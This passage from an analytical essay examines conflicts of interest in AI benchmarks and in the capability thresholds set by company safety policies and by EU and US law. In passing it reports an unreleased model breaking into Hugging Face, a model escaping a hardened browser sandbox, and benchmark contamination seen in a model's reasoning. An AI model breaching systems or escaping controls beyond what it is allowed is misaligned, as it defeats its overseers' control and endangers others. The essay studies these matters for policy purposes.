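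OpenAI funded FrontierMath but did not keep the lead on it. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026, and the top model was Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported. A review had found errors in 42% of the original problems. Correcting them raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. If a contract had promised payment at a fixed FrontierMath score, the correction would have brought the payment closer even though no model had improved.

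### OpenAI's own tests of economic work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "economically valuable work", and in September 2025 the company released GDPval, a benchmark of such work. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. From the jobs in each sector that people do mostly at a computer, it picked the 44 occupations that account for the most total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

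Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. Graders judged Claude's work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons, against 38.8% for OpenAI's best model, GPT-5. That ranking, and OpenAI's decision to publish it, suggest that the company did not design GDPval to make its own models look good at launch.

A company can benefit from writing a test even if it doesn't get the top score at first, because it knows what earns a high score and can work toward it. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on its own test of office work. Some or all of the gain may reflect real improvement at that work, but outsiders can't easily tell because OpenAI published only 220 of the tasks.

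GDPval also measures less than the charter requires. Its headline score counts ties, whereas the charter requires AI to *outperform* people. A system that beat the experts in 40% of comparisons and tied in another 30% would score 70%. The tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, so they barely test autonomy, which the charter also requires. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of American wages, so even a perfect score would not cover most economically valuable work.

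A month after GDPval came out, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to let an expert panel verify any declaration of AGI. A panel looking for evidence about economically valuable work would very likely have turned to GDPval, although OpenAI did not present it as a test for AGI. OpenAI had written the benchmark and would have saved money if the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

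SWE-bench is a programming test that academic researchers released in 2023. A model receives a bug report from a real open-source project and writes a fix, which automatic tests then check. Some tasks were unfair or impossible, so in 2024 OpenAI sensibly had software engineers review 1,699 of them. It kept 500, under the name SWE-bench Verified. This roughly doubled the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 16% on the original tasks to 33.2% on the new set.

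SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of AI progress in programming. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, urged other developers to do the same, and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts and found flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. For example, one task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description, so a correct fix could fail. A model that solved every task except the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

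The other reason was contamination. OpenAI tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve without prior knowledge of them. Those tasks make up 6 percentage points of the score, more than the usual gap between the leading models.

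The signs of strategic redefinition described earlier are mixed here. The timing suited OpenAI, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9%. The replacement OpenAI recommended, SWE-bench Pro, suited it too. Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on that benchmark, according to Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, while OpenAI had reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2, although the two figures come from different harnesses.

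On the other hand, OpenAI published its evidence, which reflected as badly on its own model as on any other. The tasks are public, so outsiders can check the audit and rescore models on the tasks that pass it. Others without OpenAI's stake reached a similar view, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI was probably right to drop the test, even though doing so was also in its interest.

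OpenAI's broader recommendation, that more tests be written privately, deserves more doubt. It gave GDPval as an example, since tasks that never appear on the web cannot leak into training data by accident. But OpenAI itself has access to GDPval's unpublished tasks. A competitor could reasonably prefer a contaminated public test that every developer has seen to a clean one that only OpenAI has seen.

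### Selective testing on Chatbot Arena

Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, sells training data to AI developers. Meta, itself an AI developer, bought 49% of the company in 2025. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in a post without mentioning who made it.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began as an academic project, is the best-studied example of an evaluator with commercial ties. A user types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The votes produce ratings like those used in chess. LMArena, the company that now runs the leaderboard, began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025.

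*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) analyzed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers and found that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

Private testing also gave developers data about what users ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained a small model on varying amounts of it. The model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% with none of the data to 49.9% when the data made up most of the training mix. Its score on a general knowledge test did not improve, which suggests that the training made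 its answers more appealing to the site's users without making it more capable in other ways.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models Chatbot Arena ranks, so they too had a stake in the findings. Their evidence is mostly votes and repeatable experiments, which matters more than who employed them.

#### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions of a model. Luck in the voting typically moves each rating up or down by 10 points. The average of the 27 ratings will be about right, but the highest will be about 20 points too high. With two versions, the highest would be about 6 points too high, and with ten, about 15.

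A 20-point advantage means that users would prefer the model's answers about 53% of the time. This small difference in quality can move a model up several places near the top of a crowded leaderboard. If each version has a 5% chance of reaching first place by luck, a company that tests 27 versions has a 75% chance that at least one will.

LMArena defended private testing by arguing that if the versions really differ in quality, picking the winner also picks a better model, so part of the gain is real. It said that the practice helps developers learn what people prefer, that any developer may use it, and that a developer who submits fewer versions is not treated unfairly. It also disputed some of the paper's figures and pointed out that people keep voting after a model's release.

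New votes correct the error. If a rating based on 3,000 votes is 20 points too high, another 27,000 votes shrink the error to about 2 points. But by then the company has already launched its model and received press coverage. Extra votes also can't help if the company releases a different model from the one it tested.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, which it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, said Meta's interpretation of its policy was not what it expected, and tightened the rules. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different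 models for different benchmarks.

Meta at least labelled its entry experimental, so a careful reader could have noticed that it differed from the released version. A contract that paid out when a model reached the top three on a leaderboard would need to require that the version tested be the version sold.

### How test settings decide the result

Test settings can decide whether a model reaches a milestone. GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same ARC-AGI-3 games because the settings differed in what the model could remember.

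In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes between moves. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
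| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If a contract had set the milestone at 85% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming a harness, whoever chose the harness would decide whether Astra met it. Astra would miss the milestone at every effort level in the standard harness and pass at every level in the other.

Both harnesses are legitimate because they measure different things. The standard one gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes comparisons fair, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what paying customers get. It is arguably also closer to what the human players had, since they could remember their earlier moves. It was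 also cheaper to run, at about $19,000 for the best result, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

ARC Prize had been stricter when it released the benchmark in March 2026. Its official leaderboard then excluded custom harnesses, The Decoder reported, because ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the engineers who had built tools around it. It had good evidence for the rule, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one familiar game with a hand-designed harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategy for any particular game. ARC Prize was also right to keep the standard score and publish both scores together, with labels.

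OpenAI was less careful in its launch announcement, which said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and did not mention the harness in the summary at the top. A draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists gave 98.6%, according to Forlini. That matches Astra's result at maximum effort, while 99.9% matches its result at high effort. OpenAI notes on its page that its scores are the highest at any level of effort. Taking the best of six settings inflates a score just as taking the best of several models does, though here it added only about one point.

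#### Scores that changed after the launch

OpenAI also revised several of its launch results without announcing the changes. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's listed hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, had fallen from 4.2% to 2% within hours. By the next day it was back at 4.2%.

Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 also changed. Astra stayed at 97.6%, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so Fable's scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. The initial drop of four problems doubled Astra's apparent lead.

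OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some of the changes helped its rivals, including two Anthropic models that gained between one and two points on a test of medical questions. Vincent Sunn Chen leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, which sells data to AI developers. He told Forlini that such changes are common in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies report what they changed whenever they revise a score.

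This looks more like haste than deception, since a company trying to mislead people would hardly have restored the worse figures a day later. But nobody outside OpenAI could tell which numbers were right. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy noted that OpenAI's technical report gave barely any details of the hallucination test, not even how many questions it contained.

### The case for tests that developers build

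It would be simpler to ignore every benchmark that an interested company has touched, but the public would lose a lot of good evidence.

Good tests are expensive. A commenter on LessWrong estimated from Epoch AI's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks. Few universities or charities would spend as much on a test that may be out of date in two years. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI.

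Developers also have information about their models that outsiders don't. OpenAI first suspected contamination when it read GPT-5.2's private reasoning, which an outside evaluator would not have seen. The model had answered a task correctly, but in its reasoning it recalled the release notes of the software it was supposed to be fixing.

Developers have some reason to want accurate tests, because a lab that misjudges its own models will waste money on the wrong research. This applies best to tests a lab uses internally. When a lab advertises a score, it can prefer a flattering one even if it knows how well the model really performs.

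A benchmark can be unsound even when its authors have no financial stake in the results. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, whose authors included many academics with nothing to sell. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none.

### Disclosure, holdouts and statements of financial interest

The easiest remedy is to disclose who paid. In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they agree to take part, and to disclose both publicly. On its page for the current version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict of interest statement. Epoch AI also disclosed that xAI had paid it to evaluate Grok 4, and said that it had signed no confidentiality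 agreement and would publish the result whatever it was. Grok 4 solved 2% of the Tier 4 problems.

ARC Prize announced its first donations from AI labs in 2025. It said that the money would pay for more and better games, that donations do not influence its testing or the scores it verifies, and that all the donors had accepted its standard testing policy.

LMArena has the more difficult conflict because the companies it ranks can also be its repeat customers. Besides the fact that LMArena sells evaluations, readers would need to know which ranked companies are customers, roughly how much of its revenue each provides, and how many private versions each tested before publishing a score.

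Disclosure only helps if it reaches the people who see the score. Our World in Data, which publishes charts of FrontierMath results, notes beside them that OpenAI funded the test and that its models are among those tested. In the summary at the top of its Astra announcement, OpenAI highlights a 98% score on Tier 4 but does not say who funded the test.

Disclosure can also backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published as *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough. Guessing the value of coins is very different from benchmarking AI,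 but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

Holdout sets do more because they can reveal an unfair advantage, not just the possibility of one. FrontierMath's history suggests that the evaluator should own the held-out questions and withhold both questions and answers from every developer. The set should also be large enough to detect an advantage worth worrying about, and FrontierMath's 53 held-out problems were too few for that.

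Running the test can also leak the questions, because a commercial model normally runs on its developer's own servers, where the developer could record them. Epoch AI avoided this with one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, by running it on another company's servers, which was possible because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, so the evaluator has to either replace the questions after each use or trust the developer's promise not to look at them.

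Keeping some tasks secret also can't fix a badly chosen test. If GDPval counts ties too generously, it will do so on the secret tasks as well as the public ones.

Statements of financial interest cover individuals. Medical journals ask authors to list their shares, fees and patents, and an organization running a benchmark could ask the same of the people who write its questions, grade the answers or decide when to correct an error. Epoch AI's disclosures about OpenAI's funding would not show whether a grader owned shares in a competitor. On GDPval, where professionals judge which of two pieces of work is better, blind grading already limits the harm from such interests, because a grader who doesn't know which work came from a model has difficulty favoring that model. The statements matter more for people whose decisions can't be made blind, such as whoever decides that a test has become too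 flawed to use.

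## Capability thresholds that trigger safety duties and legal obligations

A capability threshold is a level of ability, or a stand-in for it such as training compute, above which a safety policy or a law imposes duties on a developer. Reaching AGI might once have saved OpenAI billions of dollars, but crossing one of these thresholds costs money. A developer whose new model can break into well-defended computers may have to delay the release, pay for extra monitoring and limit what customers can do with the model. The developer therefore has a financial interest in finding that the model is below the threshold.

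OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much a capability threshold can delay development and add to the computing power it needs. In the summer of 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI took these steps partly because of a threshold and partly because another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

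Suppose the duties would cost a lab $300 million, and outsiders would have a 10% chance of discovering an unreported threshold crossing. A lab that cared only about money would report the crossing only if discovery would cost it more than $3 billion. In general, discovery has to cost more than *D*/*q* for such a lab to report, where *D* is the cost of the duties and *q* is the chance of discovery. Because developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, *q* may be small.

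Developers also have a financial incentive to warn that a model is dangerously good at hacking, because the warning advertises the model to security companies. OpenAI, for example, planned to offer Astra's advanced abilities to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. But a developer doesn't need a formal finding to get this benefit, since it can advertise a model's hacking scores without conceding that the model has crossed a threshold.

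### One model, two verdicts

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it came close to using a generous test of AGI and a strict test of dangerous capability at the same time. While Greg Brockman was welcoming reporters to the AGI era, the company also had to rate Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. One of the framework's categories is AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a model reaches the "High" level in this category if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' output in 2024.

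*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety assessment of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In November, the company described Astra as the first model it had deployed externally at that level, so the September model had not officially reached it. OpenAI's president thought Astra might be AGI, but the company's own ratings implied that it helped OpenAI's researchers less than a good human assistant would have.

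The two verdicts could both be right. The High level depends on a model's effect on research, and even a very capable assistant may not speed up a laboratory that is short of computing power. Brockman was also giving a personal opinion and offered no definition. But the charter's definition requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Such a system should be at least as useful as a mid-career engineer, so anyone who relied on that definition would have trouble accepting both verdicts.

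The pattern suits OpenAI's interests, since the AGI claim was free publicity and a High rating would have brought security requirements. Avoiding those requirements probably helped OpenAI little, though, because it had already rated Astra at the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity and tightened its security for that reason. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company harshly, gave it credit for admitting in November that the next model had reached High "rather than dodging".

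### Who applies the companies' thresholds

The leading developers wrote their own thresholds and decide for themselves when a model has crossed one. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has the most detailed rules. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

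| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Four, covering known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for several kinds of misuse and for automated AI research, with warning tests set to go off earlier |
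| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Management, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils |
| Who may change the definition | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and help choose its board. The trust gives Anthropic the strongest check of the three on changes to a definition. It has less influence over individual findings, which the chief executive and the officer make before informing the trust and the board. But when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its models' risks with those its competitors already impose, the board and the trust must approve the decision. This extra approval is sensible because almost any company in a race can make that argument.

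OpenAI's advisory group consists of the company's own leaders, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the group only makes recommendations. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process. At all three companies, the people who make the finding work for the company that would bear the cost.

Little outside review covers the threshold finding itself. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a risk report if it has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out too much for readers to judge that conclusion. This rule therefore does not require a review when Anthropic finds that a model is below the threshold, which is when an outside opinion would be most useful. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand a review at any time, which matters more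 than the automatic rule. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right.

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they evaluate its models' alignment (whether the models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

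### Thresholds treated as crossed on suspicion

Despite these incentives, both Anthropic and OpenAI have applied the duties above a threshold before they were sure that a model had crossed it.

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards called ASL-3, which protect against theft of the model and its use to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold that requires these safeguards. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model, but could no longer do so for Opus 4.

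This result depended a lot on how Anthropic had written the rule. In October 2024 it had stopped relying on tests specified in advance and begun to require "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds", according to its policy's changelog. Under such a rule, doubt triggers the safeguards, so a company can't save money by running weak tests and reporting unclear results.

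Anthropic had also loosened the ASL-3 security standard eight days before, on May 14, 2025. A footnote had excused the company from defending against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic widened this exception to cover all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the standard mainly addressed the danger of many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft by one of a few employees. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected that the company had weakened its security requirements about a week before it announced that it was meeting them.

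The argument about insiders is reasonable, and Anthropic published the change. But a company that must soon meet a standard has a strong incentive to conclude that part of it is unnecessary, so the argument would have been more persuasive a year earlier. The case also shows that a developer can be strict in judging whether a model has crossed a threshold but lenient about the duties that crossing it triggers.

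#### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's decision on Astra was more expensive, since the company paused any internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had concluded on the night of August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

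A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from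 an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI could have avoided this conclusion by arguing that the expert assessments it described covered only one browser and one operating system, and that two systems are not "many". Instead, it read its own definition strictly, against its immediate financial interest. The Hugging Face breach may help explain why, since a company that had recently lost control of one model would have faced serious consequences for understating the abilities of the next.

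The finding delayed Astra's release but didn't prevent it. In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it released the model two days later. The framework sets no figure for "sufficiently". Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had other layers of protection behind the refusals. Judging whether these safeguards were enough was harder than judging whether Astra was good at hacking, and OpenAI made that judgment itself as the launch approached. The conflict of interest remains when a company's discretion shifts from deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold to deciding whether its safeguards are sufficient.

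OpenAI had also left much of what would follow from reaching the Critical level undecided until it knew which model would be affected. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that the company had not yet specified its responses to that level. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* set only a general requirement that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well as before release. OpenAI worked out the details in August 2026, when Astra was already in training. So far the new rules have added duties, which is evidence against a self-serving motive. The rewritten framework will be a better test of that motive, because OpenAI is drafting it when models have already reached the top of the old scale.

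### How Anthropic relaxed its policy

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

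Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, they set the pace of development, and the careful company loses the chance to do safety research on the best models. The total risk might then be higher than if nobody had paused. Anthropic admits this "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The case against the change is that an exception for competitive pressure covers nearly every situation in which the pledge would matter. A pledge to pause is useful only when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and it will have one mainly when competitors are close behind. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors. The timing is also awkward. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But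 it said that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic can reply that an honest smaller promise is better than a larger one it would break. In the new version, the company also added regular public risk reports and said it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the policy does not cover.

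#### When does AI speed up AI research?

A smaller series of changes shows how much can depend on wording. Anthropic's most demanding threshold concerns AI that automates research. Under the July 2026 text, a model crosses it if Anthropic determines that one of two things is true:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
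- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally increase their effective scale (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of their methods) ninefold in a year. Two such years would bring an 81-fold increase, so doubling the speed would require achieving that increase in one year.

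The February version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers thought this might mean researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities. That condition is harder to meet, because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double progress if computing power is scarce.

In July Anthropic also settled that the threshold compares progress with its past pace, rather than with the pace people could achieve without AI. Suppose research becomes harder, so that yearly improvement would fall from ninefold to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, because people alone would need two years to achieve the same ninefold improvement. The threshold remains uncrossed, however, because progress is no faster than it used to be.

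Anthropic argues that in such a case the existing trend would probably continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. That purpose is coherent, but the slowdown might be temporary. If a new generation of chips ended it, progress could accelerate sharply, and the AI tools responsible would already have been in use for some time without triggering the threshold's duties.

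Both clarifications made the threshold harder to cross, which benefits Anthropic because crossing it can make outside review compulsory and is a condition of several other commitments. Two consecutive revisions in Anthropic's favor are weak evidence that self-interest motivated them. Anthropic published its reasons for each change, and its remark that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" is easy to believe. It could remove most of the doubt by publishing whether each new model crosses the threshold under both the old wording and the new.

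The change in the burden of proof matters more than either clarification. The 2024 rule required Anthropic to show that a model was well below a threshold. Under the July 2026 text, the research threshold counts as crossed "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds, so it would not count as crossed if an investigation were inconclusive.

### Promises about other companies' progress

OpenAI promises in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements but suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

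For the pledge to apply, OpenAI would have to decide that a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously, is ahead and will probably succeed within two years. The rival holds most of the information needed for the last two judgments and has good reason to keep it secret. The pledge gives no outsider a role in the decision. Deciding that the pledge applies would also end OpenAI's business as an independent competitor, a far greater loss than the cost of any safety duty.

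A declaration of AGI could cancel the pledge. If OpenAI has already built AGI, as Brockman personally believes, no other project can come close to building it first. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have drawn this conclusion, but the pledge's wording allows it, so a loose definition of AGI would release the company from its most expensive promise.

The two-year estimate is the easiest part to delegate. OpenAI could name a group of independent forecasters and publish their estimate every six months. It would be harder to find a neutral judge of whether a rival is "value-aligned".

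Anthropic has made more specific promises of the same kind. If it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will match those protections or wait. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. This uncertainty favors the company, because one secretive laboratory, about which nobody can have clear evidence, would be enough to keep both promises from taking effect.

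### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers who wanted a threshold that companies could not easily reinterpret chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values the model learns) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

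| Law | Compute threshold | Further condition | Who can change the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ operations | None, though the Commission can also designate smaller models | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | The main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The state legislature |
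| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025, in effect from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | The state legislature |

Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold and below both American ones.

In the EU, a general-purpose model that meets the threshold is presumed to carry systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. In the same notification, the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, but the Commission decides. If the Commission has designated a model as carrying systemic risk, its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

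This arrangement deals with the conflict of interest better than the companies' policies do. The developer produces the evidence, but a public authority holds the other three powers, and a developer that wants an exemption has to prove its case. The Commission can also change the figure without new legislation. This is useful when the technology changes every few months, but it also means companies can always lobby for a different figure.

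Neither American law has a comparable procedure for claiming an exemption, so a developer that disagreed that the law covered it would have to argue in court about how many operations it had used. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions.

SB 53 uses compute only to decide which companies have duties. It lets each large developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer must publish them in a framework and explain how it tests for them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days, which limits quiet revisions.

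Companies and lawmakers influence each other. GovAI observes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Developers who chose their own thresholds in 2023 therefore helped shape later law, though they may not have intended to. Laws and company policies can still define the same term differently. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while Anthropic's policy uses the term in its ordinary sense and leaves the statutory version to a separate document.

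The penalties vary widely. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million, so if the lab could save $300 million by evading its duties, the fine would deter it only if it expected at least a one-in-three chance of being caught. California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. That would hardly deter a company from saving $300 million, but complying with SB 53 costs far less than that, since it mostly means publishing documents and reporting incidents.

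### Compute or capability?

Compute has the great advantage of being hard to dispute. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an inspector could check the figure against the number of chips, the time they ran and the electricity bill. A compute threshold also avoids judgments about vague terms, such as whether two hardened systems count as "many".

But compute is a weak indicator of what a model can do. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill with a compute threshold in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. A fixed threshold also becomes less reliable each year as developers learn to get more from the same computing power. If efficiency improves threefold a year, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years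 and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. The last figure is below even the European threshold.

Developers can also reduce the count without giving up much ability by training a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation) or by giving a finished model more computing time for each answer. Legislators can include such techniques in the count, as California does with fine-tuning, but each addition makes the count harder to check.

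Capability tests address the real concern but require more discretion. Anthropic's experience is a warning to anyone who wants to write such a test into law. Its 2023 policy specified particular tests and a safety margin. Evaluators had to identify a model as approaching danger when it had only about a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. A year later Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It dropped the figure. It believed that tests fixed in advance might miss new dangers or set off false alarms.

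Compute and capability thresholds work best in sequence. Regulators can use compute to decide which developers have to investigate, since a false alarm at that stage leads only to some unnecessary testing, and then use capability to decide which safeguards those developers need. The EU's rules already work roughly this way, because the Commission can exempt a model above the compute threshold and designate one below it based on its abilities. The conflict of interest is then greatest at the second stage, where a company has the most to lose and the evidence is easiest to dispute.

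### Lobbying over where the threshold falls

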